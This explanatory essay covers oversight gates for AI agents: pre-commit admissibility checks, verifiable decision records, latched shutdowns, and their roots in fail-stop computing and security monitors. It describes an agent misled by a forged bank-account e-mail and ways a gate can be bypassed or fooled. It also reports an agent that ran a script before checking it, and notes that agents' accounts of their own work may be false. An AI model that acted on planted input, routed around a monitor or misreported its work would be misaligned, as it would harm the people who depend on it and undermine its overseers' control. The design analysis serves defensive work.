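# Checking AI output before it takes effect, recording each decision, and shutting down on invalid output

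## The design and its origins

Engineers can build three safeguards around an AI system without changing the system itself. A component outside the system checks every output or action before it takes effect, and releases or withholds it. Each decision is recorded in a form that an outsider can verify later. An invalid output triggers a shutdown that the AI system cannot undo. These safeguards are older than the AI systems they now apply to, and come from fault-tolerant computing, security monitoring and industrial safety. Since 2025, many proposals have applied them to AI agents, which use a large language model to carry out tasks by calling software tools.

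The *admissibility check* is the test an AI output must pass before it takes effect, and the *gate* is the component that runs it. Each *decision record* stores one proposal, the rules and data that applied to it, the decision and the reason. A *latched shutdown* persists until an authority outside the system resets it.

### A payment agent

AI agents increasingly authorize payments, send e-mail, modify databases and deploy code, according to *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a preprint on the stop controls in software frameworks for agents.

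Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent proposes 10,000 payments a day in 200 parallel sessions, or about 50 per session. No payment may exceed €50,000. About five proposals a day, or one in 2,000, are invalid. These figures are illustrative, but the situation is realistic. No person could read every proposal carefully, and a bank transfer is hard to reverse.

In one session the agent reads an invoice for €12,400 from a packaging supplier and proposes to pay it. The agent cannot send the payment order to the bank itself, because only the gate holds the bank credentials. The gate checks the proposal against the company's own data and finds that the amount is under the limit, the supplier is in the company's register, the account number matches the register, and no earlier payment has settled the invoice. The gate writes the decision record and then sends the order. Once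 the bank has accepted the order, neither the agent nor the gate can revoke it alone. This acceptance is the *commit point*, and the check can prevent a wrong payment only if it happens before then.

In another session, the agent reads an e-mail, apparently from a supplier of machine parts, that announces a new bank account. The agent proposes to pay €31,800 into it. The amount is well under the limit and the invoice is genuine, but the account number does not match the register. The gate blocks the payment, records the verdict and the failed comparison, and stops the session. The agent cannot restart it. Someone in the finance department with authority over the gate has to read the record, find out where the account number came from, and reset the session. The other 199 sessions may share the fault, and whether to stop them too depends on how much working time the company will give up to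 protect against it.

The gate can err in two ways. It may halt a session over a valid payment, which is a *spurious stop*, or let an invalid payment through, which is a *missed violation*. A gate that enforced only the €50,000 limit would have released the €31,800, and the five invalid payments could then cost the company up to €250,000 a day.

### The fail-stop processor

The idea of halting before an error gets out comes from research on fault-tolerant computers. In *Fail-Stop Processors*, Schlichting and Schneider (1983) proposed a processor that automatically halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. They illustrated the method with the design of a process control system. A year later, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, Schneider explained why such a processor would be useful. A faulty processor can behave arbitrarily. It can output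 wrong results or destroy critical data, and other processors may then act on what they read from it. If a faulty processor always stopped instead, programmers would have a far simpler kind of failure to plan for. Schneider defined such a processor by three properties.

The *halt on failure* property requires a processor to halt instead of making an erroneous state change that other processors could see. Errors that stay inside the processor are allowed. Similarly, the payment agent may draft any number of wrong payments as long as the gate stops them from reaching the bank.

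If a processor only halts, the other processors cannot tell whether it has stopped or is just slow. The *failure status* property means that any processor can detect when another has failed and therefore halted. Some designs use timeouts for this, but Schneider pointed out that timeouts work only if the processors' clocks run in step. Otherwise two processors might disagree about whether a third has halted, which would be disastrous if it has not. In the payment system, a second session might take over an invoice from a session that is still running, and the company would pay twice. The latched shutdown corresponds to the failure status property because it leaves a lasting mark that everyone else can read.

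The *stable storage* property divides a processor's memory into volatile storage, which is lost in a failure, and stable storage, which survives any failure and can always be read by every other processor. Another machine can therefore pick up the interrupted task, so a system that needs N processors for its work and has to survive f failures needs N + f fail-stop processors. The decision record is the counterpart of Schneider's stable storage, though the likeness is looser here. The record holds what an outsider needs to judge a verdict, rather than what another processor needs to continue the work, and that outsider may not trust the company that runs the machines.

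### Building one from ordinary processors

Real processors have none of these properties, as Schneider acknowledged, and most do not even approximate them well. He therefore showed how to build a *k-fail-stop processor*, a group of ordinary machines that behaves like one fail-stop processor unless more than k failures occur among its components.

In this construction, k + 1 processors each run a copy of the same program, and 2k + 1 processors each hold a copy of the stable storage. Other machines can see the program's work only by reading the stable storage, so it is enough to catch errors at the moment of writing. To write, each program copy sends its request to all the storage copies through a Byzantine agreement protocol, which ensures that all working recipients settle on the same message even if a faulty sender gives them different versions. Each storage copy waits for a fixed time,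 long enough for every request made at that moment to arrive. If it then holds exactly one write request from each of the k + 1 program copies, and all the requests are identical, it performs the write. Otherwise, it sets a variable named "failed" to true and sends a halt message to every program copy. A program copy halts once it has received halt messages from at least k + 1 storage copies, so k faulty storage copies cannot stop it on their own.

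A write succeeds only if "failed" is false, so no write succeeds after it becomes true. Any processor can still request a value, including that of "failed", from all the storage copies and accept the one that at least k + 1 of them return.

For k = 1 there are five processors, two running program copies and three running storage copies. (Schneider's paper gives the general total as 3k + 1, but its terms add up to 3k + 2.) Suppose the program keeps a running total of payments to one supplier, and the correct value is €12,400. Both program copies request that value, and the storage copies write it. Later the correct total is €20,000, but a memory fault in one program copy changes it to €90,000. Because the two requests now differ, the storage copies set "failed", send their halt messages and keep the old total of €12,400. Both program copies halt, although one had the right answer, because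 the difference shows that there is an error but not which answer is wrong. In Schneider's recovery scheme, the halted processors run diagnostics, and those that pass return to service. If one of the three storage copies is faulty, the other two still give matching answers and work continues.

The design uses two program copies but three storage copies because detecting k failures takes only k + 1 copies, whereas masking them, so that the system carries on with the right answer, takes 2k + 1. Schneider compared the two approaches for whole systems. By his formulas, a workload that needs ten processors and has to survive one failure takes 30 machines if every program runs in triplicate with majority voting. With eleven fail-stop processors it takes 25, provided that one machine can hold storage copies for all eleven. However, moving a halted task to another processor takes time, and an application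 with tight deadlines may not be able to wait.

Two failures can defeat the k = 1 version. If both program copies go wrong in the same way and request the same false total, the storage copies receive two identical requests and write that total. If two storage copies fail, the working copies are no longer a majority. A larger k lets the group withstand more failures, but any real machine has finitely many parts, so a finite number of failures could disable all of its error detection. Schneider therefore held that finite hardware can only approximate a fail-stop processor.

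### From broken machines to wrong proposals

Schneider's comparison assumes that two working copies of a program produce the same result from the same input, so a difference between them means that something has broken. This holds for ordinary deterministic programs, but two runs of the same language model may differ even when both answers are acceptable, because such models usually choose their words partly at random. Two runs may also agree on something false. If the company ran its payment agent twice on the e-mail about the new bank account, both runs might well propose paying the same €31,800 to the same wrong account. The hardware would have run the model correctly both times, and the comparison would detect no error.

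Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *Towards Drive-by-Wire Automobiles*, a paper on electronic braking and steering, Isermann observed that software faults are generally systematic, not random, so duplicating the same software does not help against them. His remedy was to use diverse programs, written by different teams, in different languages or built with different compilers. For the payment agent, this would mean adding a second, different model, but that model would still read the same forged e-mail. When several redundant components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*, and adding more copies does not protect against it.

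Restarting is also less useful. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray of Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, reported on 132 software faults from the error logs of several dozen systems. Only one persisted when a second process repeated the failed operation. Gray argued that most of the faults came from rare, temporary conditions. The forged e-mail, however, will still be there when the session restarts.

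The payment system needs a definition of valid output that does not depend on comparing copies. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) helps clarify this need by distinguishing failures to comply with a specification from failures caused by a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was supposed to do. A gate can catch departures from a written rule but not gaps in the rule, and it can judge only what it can observe. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a preprint by a single author, offers a proof that a set of declared conditions will hold whatever an agent proposes, even if the proposal is deliberately malicious. The guarantee excludes badly specified conditions, which the system will still enforce.

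Such controls can work even if an agent's behaviour is unpredictable, though unpredictability is also used as an argument against them. *SoK* (2025), a preprint survey of authorization in language-model agents (the title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge"), notes that an agent executes a program it assembles at runtime from natural-language instructions. The survey concludes that predicting whether an agent will take a given sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Even if right, this conclusion concerns predicting behaviour from arbitrary inputs, whereas the gate only has to check a proposal it has already received. A few lines of code can determine whether €31,800 is under the limit and whether an account number is in a register. The survey's conclusion is therefore a reason to check each action as it comes and rely less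 on assessing the agent beforehand.

### Words for failure behaviour

Fault-tolerant computing has several easily confused terms for what a system does when it fails. A *fail-stop* system halts before an erroneous result becomes visible, and others can detect that it has halted. A *fail-silent* component, in Isermann's definition, switches itself off and stays quiet so that it does not wrongly influence other components, but this alone does not guarantee that they will notice. A *fail-fast* module, in Gray's account, either functions correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. A *fail-safe* system has, or can reach, a condition after failure in which it causes no harm (a *safe state*). Avižienis and colleagues define it more broadly as a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after one failure, which Isermann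 considered necessary where no safe state is immediately available.

The admissibility check most closely resembles Gray's fail-fast software, whose processes also test content. They routinely check their inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and stop on any error. Stopping is acceptable for the payment agent because it only delays payment of an invoice. A moving car with purely electronic brakes still has to be able to brake, so systems of that kind need a fallback controller or a spare that takes over.

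### The combination in current proposals

The combination of check, record and latched shutdown is a design pattern found across proposals that differ in which parts they include. It is not an established standard. The proposals described below are recent preprints, and their results have not yet been independently replicated.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) comes close to the full design. Its gate checks the trace of an agent's actions without calling a language model, its log has authenticated checkpoints, and the system halts on any detection. When the agent exhausts a budget for risk or for irreversible actions, the system halts and refers the matter to the operator. However, one of the gate's triggers is an irreversible action that has already succeeded and coincides with other signs of trouble. At the payment company, a gate with only that trigger would miss the first fraudulent transfer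 and prevent the second. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) focuses on how a halt is resolved. Only a named human can resolve an agent's persistent halt, and a cryptographic record proves who took control and on what evidence. The preprint reports tests on 3,812 halt events and 1,800 adversarial attempts.

Other papers describe the check and the record without the shutdown. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) places the authorization decision outside the model and keeps linked records of both accepted and rejected operations. Its check *fails closed*, meaning it blocks an action when it cannot reach a decision, whereas a check that *fails open* would let the action through. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) requires a current decision record before any irreversible or externally binding action proceeds.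 If such an action is deficient, the responses include denying it or pausing it for a new decision.

*OperAItor* (2026) applies the pattern to chemical plants. An agent submits a record with each proposed intervention, and gates check it first for completeness, then for matters such as command authority and the plant's operating mode. In one configuration, a further gate projects the next 30 minutes with and without the intervention and compares the two. If the intervention fails a gate, the agent receives violation codes and suggested remedies and may try again, whereas a latched shutdown would have prevented another attempt until a person intervened.

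Even the form of the decision record is not settled. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes the logging standards as still in development, with the international ISO/IEC 24970 at the final-draft stage and the European prEN 18229-1 under approval.

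## Deciding what counts as admissible output

A gate cannot enforce some rules, however carefully programmers implement them. The limits are clearest for the simplest kind of gate, which watches a program step by step and can only stop it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules this kind of gate can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

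His analysis covers firewalls, operating-system kernels and any other mechanism that monitors a program's steps and terminates the program just before a forbidden one. Compilers and theorem provers fall outside it because they examine a program's text and can analyze all its possible runs, whereas a monitor observes only one run up to the present.

Schneider represents each run of a program as an *execution*, a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A security policy can be any test on the whole set of a program's executions, but a monitor that can only stop the program can enforce only policies that meet three conditions. First, the policy must accept or reject each execution on its own, because the monitor has no access to the others. Second, if the policy rejects the steps so far, it must also reject every continuation, because the program might end at any moment and the monitor cannot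 rely on later steps to repair a violation. Third, every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps, or the monitor could never act on it. Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, the usual term in program verification for rules that some "bad thing" never happens. The bad thing need not be dangerous, so a rule that every payment order must carry an invoice number is also a safety property.

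One of Schneider's example rules, meant to prevent data leaks, forbids a program to send a message after it has read a file. The automaton for this rule starts in the state "no file read", where it accepts every step. A FileRead step moves it to the state "file read", where it accepts every step except Send. The monitor checks each step against the automaton before the program takes it, and terminates the program if the automaton has no transition for that step. If a program sends two messages, reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send a third message, the monitor terminates it before it sends the third. A fixed list of permitted operations could not express this rule, because the third message may be identical to the first two.

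The payment company also needs this kind of memory, because a fraudster could get around its €50,000 limit by collecting €60,000 through two invoices of €30,000. An automaton can prevent this by keeping a daily total for each supplier, but the company then has to decide what counts as one execution. If each of the 200 sessions kept its own total, two sessions could each pay the fraudster €30,000. The gate therefore has to check the proposals from all sessions as a single sequence.

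An automaton also matches the informal rule only if its definition of Send covers every way of sending a message. Schneider warned that some of these ways may lie deep inside the system, and a program could bypass the check by using any that the definition omits.

Access control meets Schneider's conditions. A violation occurs when someone attempts an operation without the necessary right, and the steps up to that attempt are enough to prove it. The payment agent's supplier register works this way.

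A monitor cannot enforce an information-flow policy exactly. Such a policy limits what an observer can infer, which depends on executions that never took place. Suppose an agent knows the highest price its company would accept and offers a supplier €31,800. The offer reveals something about that price only if a different price would have led to a different offer, and a monitor cannot determine this from one offer. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a file, which also blocks harmless messages.

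Under an availability policy that nobody waits forever for a resource, no amount of waiting proves a violation, because access might come at the next step. Setting a maximum waiting time makes the policy a safety property, because any wait beyond the maximum is a visible violation. A monitor still cannot enforce a maximum measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. It can enforce a maximum measured in execution steps, because stopping the program also stops the count. A policy must therefore be a safety property for a monitor to enforce it by stopping the program, but not every safety property can be enforced like this.

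Schneider found the same limit in electronic commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop. The payment gate can likewise prevent an invoice from being paid twice, but it cannot ensure that every invoice is paid.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A gate can do more than stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker compared monitors that can only halt a program with *edit automata*, which can also suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. They judged both by whether they are *sound*, meaning that everything they let out obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that they preserve the meaning of executions that already obey it. A gate that is not sound will miss violations,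 and one that is not transparent may stop or alter valid payments.

Editing matters for rules that an execution can break at one moment and satisfy later. Suppose every payment must have a matching ledger entry, which the agent writes after it pays. A monitor that can only halt would have to block every payment or risk releasing one whose entry never comes. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both, so no payment goes out without an entry.

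Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce more than safety properties, including some *liveness properties*, which require that something good eventually happens. In practice, this works only if the agent can continue without the result of the action the gate is holding. If the agent waits for the bank's confirmation before it writes the ledger entry, and the gate waits for the ledger entry before it releases the payment, neither can proceed.

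There are some events that no gate can prevent. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be enforceable in this setting, and shows how to construct a mechanism for any policy that meets them. The payment gate can prevent an order to the bank, but it can only observe the passage of time or a supplier's change of bank. It can therefore enforce a rule against payments after 17:00, but it cannot guarantee that every approved invoice is paid before then.

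This distinction also affects how the company should word its rules. The gate can enforce a rule that the account must match the register at the moment the gate releases the order. It cannot enforce a rule that no payment may ever reach an account the supplier has closed, because the supplier can close the account a minute after the bank accepts the order.

### The payment check in layers

The gate can still check many useful rules before the commit point, using the proposal, the history and the data it holds. For the payment agent, the company can arrange these rules in five layers. A proposal must be well formed, belong to the request the agent is working on, be of a permitted kind, stay within limits and be based on current data.

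Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, give a check of this kind an exact form. Their preprint, from a security company in Chengdu, specifies an interface called EBL-Core between an agent's proposal and the authority to carry it out. In slightly simplified notation, its decision function is:

Γ(K, P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

Here x is the proposed action, with every relevant detail filled in, and I is the request behind it, in a structured form that a trusted authority has issued. K is the *root policy*, whose rules nobody can override locally. P is the *operational policy*, which adds rules that may change more often. Ev is the evidence, Ctx is the context, such as an account balance, and t is the time. The function returns a decision d, a reason r, and a derivation π that another program can check.

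The decision is "allow" only if all of these conditions hold:

WellFormed ∧ Bound ∧ Permit(K) ∧ Permit(P) ∧ EvidenceOK(K) ∧ EvidenceOK(P)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Applied to the payment agent, the layers correspond to EBL-Core's reasons for refusal as follows.

| Layer | Test for a supplier payment | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | The proposal gives one amount, one account and one invoice number | Input invalid |
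| Bound to this request | The invoice is among those that finance assigned to this session | Intent binding failed |
| Permitted | The agent may pay suppliers, and this supplier is in the register | Policy denies |
| Within limits | The amount is at most €50,000 | Policy denies |
| Based on current data | The account matches the current register, and no earlier payment has settled the invoice | Evidence unsatisfied |

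EBL-Core reports whichever failure comes first in a fixed order. The order is invalid input, a failed link to the request, refusal by the root policy, unsatisfied root evidence, and then the same two failures for the operational policy. Suppose a company's root policy requires evidence that an account is registered, and the finance department has set a temporary operational limit of €25,000. A proposal to pay €31,800 into an unregistered account fails on both grounds. The gate always gives the unsatisfied root evidence requirement as the main reason, although the derivation may also list the other failure. Investigators therefore see the suspicious account first and do not mistake the case for a routine breach of the temporary limit.

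The function classifies each piece of required evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict, and only "valid" satisfies the requirement. The operational policy may add requirements but cannot remove or reinterpret those of the root policy, so it cannot admit a proposal that the root policy alone would refuse. Finance could lower the €50,000 limit to €25,000 but could not raise it to €80,000.

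Wu and colleagues also require that the decision depend only on the declared inputs. The function may not consult an undeclared clock or network service, use random numbers, or make hidden calls to a language model. Filling in a missing field or obtaining newer evidence creates a new set of inputs, which needs a new decision. Just before the action takes effect, a further check confirms that the proposal, policies, evidence and context still match those the function approved, and that the evidence is still valid.

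Their example is a request to transfer at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to a named recipient. The agent proposes to transfer 7,500, which is below both the root limit of 10,000 and the operational limit of 9,000. The proposal passes because the evidence shows that the recipient is on an approved list, the balance is sufficient and enough people have approved the transfer. The permission covers only that exact proposal, so it no longer applies if someone changes the recipient. It also lapses when the approval expires.

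The preprint reports a small test of a reference program. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission succeeded. These tests show that the specification can run as a program for one kind of transfer, but they do not show that it would be secure in a working payment system.

A payment that passes the check can still be wrong. EBL-Core does not establish that the evidence is true, that the request reflects what anyone wanted, or that the root policy is sensible. If the fraudster had first persuaded an employee to change the account number in the supplier register, the €31,800 payment would have passed all five layers.

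### Why a high score should not offset a failure

Many systems add up signals into a score instead of requiring every condition to hold. *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, a preprint by Lavi (2026), argues against relying on such scores for consequential actions. It proposes a *Right-to-Act protocol*, which allows a decision only if it meets every required condition. The proposal is purely formal, and Lavi has not tested it on a working system.

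Suppose a payment scoring system gives equal weights of 0.25 to four signals: a normal amount, a known supplier, a genuine invoice and a matching account number. It releases any payment that scores at least 0.7. The fraudulent payment of €31,800 has only the first three signals, so it scores 0.75 and goes through, whereas the Right-to-Act protocol would block it.

Lavi's proof generalizes this example. If the other signals can reach the threshold without the required one, some decision will meet the threshold but violate the protocol. The proof depends on that condition. If the company raised the threshold to 0.8 and each signal could only be 0 or 1, no payment could pass with a missing signal, and the score would be equivalent to requiring every signal. Lavi allows for this by exempting scores that designers turn into hard constraints. The theorem is therefore modest, but in practice a manager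 who lowers the threshold to reduce refusals may not notice that a required condition has become optional.

In his case study, an online platform is about to disable a user's account. Automated flags, similarity to known abuse, high model confidence and earlier suspicious activity all favour suspension, but nobody has verified the context. A compromised device or coordinated false reports could have produced the same signals. The scoring system suspends the account, while the protocol requests more information or refers the case to someone else.

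Lavi leaves each field to define its own conditions. In this case, comparing two account numbers is easy, but deciding whether a platform has verified enough context takes judgment. If a model makes that judgment by comparing a score to a threshold, strong signals can again offset weak ones, this time within a single condition.

### Verdicts between allow and deny

A gate may block a payment because it detects a violation or because it cannot determine whether there is one. The two cases need different remedies, so several designs use different names for them. As Wu and colleagues note, the access-control standard XACML has "permit", "deny", "not applicable" and several forms of "indeterminate". Lavi's protocol divides "non-action" into deferring the decision, escalating it and requesting information.

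*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the most precise definitions. Its gate has four verdicts on a change to an agent's plan, including "allow", "deny" and "reauthorize". The gate returns "allow" when it can establish that everything the new plan could lead to stays within the approved task, and "deny" when it finds a definite violation. It returns "reauthorize" when the policy or the relevant data have changed since the agent prepared its evidence, so the plan must be checked again.

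"Indeterminate" covers missing observations, unsupported conditions, cases too large to check in full, and uncertainty from approximation. A checker that cannot list exactly what an agent could do next may examine a larger set that certainly includes all of those actions. If nothing in the larger set is unsafe, the plan is safe. If the checker finds an unsafe course of action that may not be open to the agent, it has proved neither safety nor danger, so the verdict is "indeterminate".

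For the payment agent, a mismatched account number would lead to "deny", a register that does not respond to "indeterminate", and a register entry that has changed since an earlier approval to "reauthorize". All three verdicts block the payment, but only "deny" is evidence that something is wrong with the proposal. A company that recorded every server failure as an invalid payment would overestimate how often its agent makes mistakes.

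### Rules and learned classifiers

Most of the payment rules require a gate to compare values, look up entries or keep track of earlier actions. Ordinary code can do this, and it always returns the same answer for the same inputs. These checks cannot establish whether an e-mail is genuine, whether goods arrived in the condition an invoice describes, or whether advice would harm the person who follows it.

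A gate that has to judge such matters automatically needs a *learned classifier*, a model trained on examples that people have usually labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. A classifier typically returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the gate refuses output. With a stricter threshold, the gate misses fewer violations but refuses more valid output. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the classifier separates valid output from violations perfectly.

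EBL-Core's decision function is not allowed to make hidden calls to a model, but a classifier can run beforehand and the gate can treat its score as one piece of evidence. An outsider could then reproduce the gate's decision from the recorded score, although the score itself might be wrong. Because the gate requires every condition to hold, the classifier can cause additional refusals but cannot make the gate approve a payment that has failed another check.

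The classifier's usefulness depends on how common violations are. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of invalid payments and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of valid ones. Out of 10,000 payments, five of them invalid, it would catch four and wrongly refuse about 100. Depending on what each false refusal costs, the company might do better to use the classifier only where the rules leave a question open, such as on the first payment to a newly registered account.

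An error rate also applies only to the kind of input it was measured on. A classifier may do well on past invoices and badly against a fraudster who keeps rewriting an invoice until it passes. Checking the account number against the register does not have this weakness if the register is correct.

Discussions of AI risk often call all these controls "guardrails", which can hide the differences between them. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), an announcement of a study of AI guardrails, questions whether the concept is too simple and considers safety engineering as a source of more specific ways to control risk. A more specific description of a gate could state which violations each check covers and how often it makes each kind of error, instead of calling the whole gate strong or weak.

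### An audit of investment advice

In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) tested how often AI advice would pass a check made only of deterministic rules. They turned each recommendation into proposed orders and compared these with a fixed scenario that listed the investor's holdings, available cash, permitted shares and other constraints. The check rejected orders for faults such as overspending the cash, buying shares outside the permitted list or making the portfolio too concentrated.

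Two of the rules depend on a broker's fee of $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. An order of $900 costs $2.50 in fees, but two orders of $450 cost $5, so the check rejects the split. The fee may also be no more than 1 per cent of an order, so the smallest order allowed is $2.50 / 0.01 = $250.

The check also tests for invented facts. Each scenario has a list of facts that an adviser may cite, and the check rejects any citation that is not on the list. This lookup is simpler than judging whether a fact is true, but it cannot catch a false entry in the list or a true fact that does not support the advice.

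In a first experiment, Barbieri and colleagues tested whether an adviser that agrees with a trusted reference also gives advice that an investor can carry out. They ran five scripted advisers five times on each of 120 scenarios, for 3,000 recommendations. The adviser that agreed most closely with the reference had an agreement score of 0.94, but only 58 per cent of its recommendations passed the check. In the other 42 per cent, it chose the same shares as the reference and still broke a rule. Another adviser, which the researchers had programmed to follow the rules, scored 0.92 on agreement and always passed. Because the researchers built most of the advisers to fail in particular ways, these figures show that advice can agree closely with the reference and still be inadmissible, but not how often this happens in practice.

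A second experiment tested the language models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 scenarios designed to make the fee calculations difficult. Each model answered every scenario three times under each of three prompts, giving 72 answers per model for each prompt. The table shows the share of answers that passed.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Task without extra help | 0.60 | 0.53 |
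| Rules stated in prose | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fee arithmetic already worked out | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Stating the rules made little difference. (The preprint reports a change of at most one answer, but its own rates imply about three for Opus 4.8.) Almost every answer passed once ordinary code had done the arithmetic.

Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models failed mainly at computation rather than judgment, and the evidence for this is good for GPT-5.5. With the first prompt, all its invalid answers involved arithmetic (29 splits that raised the fee and 18 orders below the minimum). Opus 4.8 usually failed by giving no amounts, which it did in 30 answers. It may have avoided a calculation it could not do reliably, but the experiment does not establish this. The failure rates are specific to these hard scenarios, since both models passed in all three scenarios of an earlier, easier set.

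The results suggest that code outside the model should calculate whatever it can, and that the gate should still check the final proposal. The rules also need testing. An earlier version of the researchers' planning program split sums between $625 and $1,000 into two orders and paid an unnecessary $2.50. The researchers found the mistake by running the program over a range of amounts, then added a permanent test for it. A systematic search like this can find mistakes in deterministic code because the code repeats them exactly.

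### Rules that are too strict

The investment check treats an unnecessary $2.50 fee as a violation, just like spending money the investor does not have. Yet some investors would gladly pay $2.50 to spread their money across two companies. A gate with this rule would reject advice that those investors consider sensible, and an audit would count each rejection as a success for the check.

Under Schneider's theory, any policy that forbids everything the original policy forbids, and more, also enforces the original. Strictness can therefore look like safety. A gate that refused all 10,000 payments each day would stop the five invalid ones, but also the 9,995 valid ones. Milder versions of this mistake are harder to notice. A limit of €10,000 would have stopped the fraudulent payment of €31,800, but also the valid payment of €12,400 to the packaging supplier.

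In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, the gate that refuses everything is sound but not transparent. They also found one policy that no monitor can satisfy, which counts every execution as a violation, even one in which nothing happens. A payment rule can contain a similar contradiction. If the company required its gate to block every payment to an unverified account and also to pay every invoice on the day it arrived, an invoice with an unverified account would leave the gate with no admissible outcome.

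A test containing only invalid proposals cannot detect excessive strictness, since a gate that refuses everything would get a perfect score. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* avoids this by pairing each invalid case with a valid one that uses the same tools. In one invalid case, an agent selects new software that nobody has reviewed and then directs customers' traffic to it. In the valid version, the agent records a review between these two steps. A gate that always banned the last step would also block the valid version, while one that always permitted it would miss the violation.

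The preprint reports that its full mechanism prevented every forbidden outcome in 48 invalid cases and completed all 48 valid counterparts. A simpler checker that examined only the sequence of actions let 11 invalid cases through, because the violations involved other factors, such as the resources involved or out-of-date evidence. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and stated the rules in a form the mechanism could decide exactly. The perfect score therefore shows that a gate can be strict without refusing valid work when its designers have anticipated the possible violations, but not how the mechanism would handle cases they did not foresee.

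## Placing the check so that no action bypasses it

A gate can check only the actions that reach it. If the payment agent has a second route to the bank, the gate can't apply the €50,000 limit or compare account numbers for payments sent that way, however carefully the company has written both rules.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, a *reference monitor* is a component that decides whether to allow each attempt to use a protected resource. The concept comes from a planning study that James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force in 1972. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) lists its three requirements: completeness (every access goes through the monitor), isolation (nobody can tamper with it) and verifiability (its developers can show that it is correct). Verifiability is a reason to keep the monitor small, since people can examine a few hundred lines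 of code far more thoroughly than an entire agent framework.

The payment gate would fail the completeness requirement if an old script on the company's server could send payment orders without going through the gate. It would fail the isolation requirement if the agent could edit the file that holds the €50,000 limit.

Completeness, also called *complete mediation*, means that every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. Giving only the gate the bank credentials ensures this for the bank connection, but not for other actions. Changes to the supplier register also have to pass through the gate, or the agent could edit the register to match a wrong account number in a payment.

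The gate also has to finish its check before the commit point, and *Stop Means Stop* points out that some actions have more than one. A card payment may consist of an authorization and a later capture of the money, and each needs its own check. If the company approves the authorization but rejects the capture, the authorization stays in effect until someone cancels it.

Software can sometimes postpone the commit point. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which a language model judges a command from a report of what the command did. If the model approves, the system keeps the resulting state and returns the output to the agent. This works for changes to files, which a system can make in a separate copy and discard, but not for a bank transfer, which the company cannot make provisionally.

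### Checks inside the model

The company could place its check in any of four positions, or combine them.

| Position | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Nothing, though they make good behaviour more likely | Any action the model takes despite them |
| The agent framework | That a tool call waits for a verdict, if the framework's scheduler enforces the wait | Parallel, repeated or late calls that the scheduler lets through |
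| A separate process | That no action submitted to it takes effect without a verdict | Actions that nobody submits |
| The network or operating system | That a program can reach only permitted destinations and files | Whether a permitted action is valid |

Instructions can work well in practice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports tests of whether coding agents crossed several boundaries they were not supposed to cross. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped and said so in all 15 runs in which an endpoint refused its request. When continuing meant destroying data, it asked a person in 11 of 15 runs and never destroyed any. But an agent that destroyed data in 18 per cent of runs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 15 runs without doing so.

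A model may also check an action but take it before seeing the result of the check. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared workspaces, includes a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 5 to run a prepared helper program. The model issued the commands to run the program and to inspect it in the same message. It gave a warning only after both had finished, and by then the program had downloaded and executed a remote script. The model received full marks for the task.

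*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the software around the model, known as the *harness*, should enforce safety. The proposed contract has a preventive side, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential side, which requires specified evidence before a task is accepted as complete. Such a harness would not accept an agent's claim to have paid an invoice without the bank's confirmation.

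Ng and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on training. Training optimizes a statistical stand-in for what people want, using a limited set of examples, but agents encounter inputs that nobody anticipated. An agent's account of its own work may also be false. A rule that a person must approve every shell command doesn't depend on the training examples or on the agent's account being true.

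Their evidence includes 52 incidents, which they classified by the part of the harness that could have prevented or limited each one. These classifications are judgments about what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can tell from a collection of failures how many others training prevented, so the incidents are better evidence for adding runtime controls than for the claim that training was irrelevant. In a separate audit of 12 agent systems, Ng and colleagues found that only two documented anything like a requirement for evidence before a task counts as complete.

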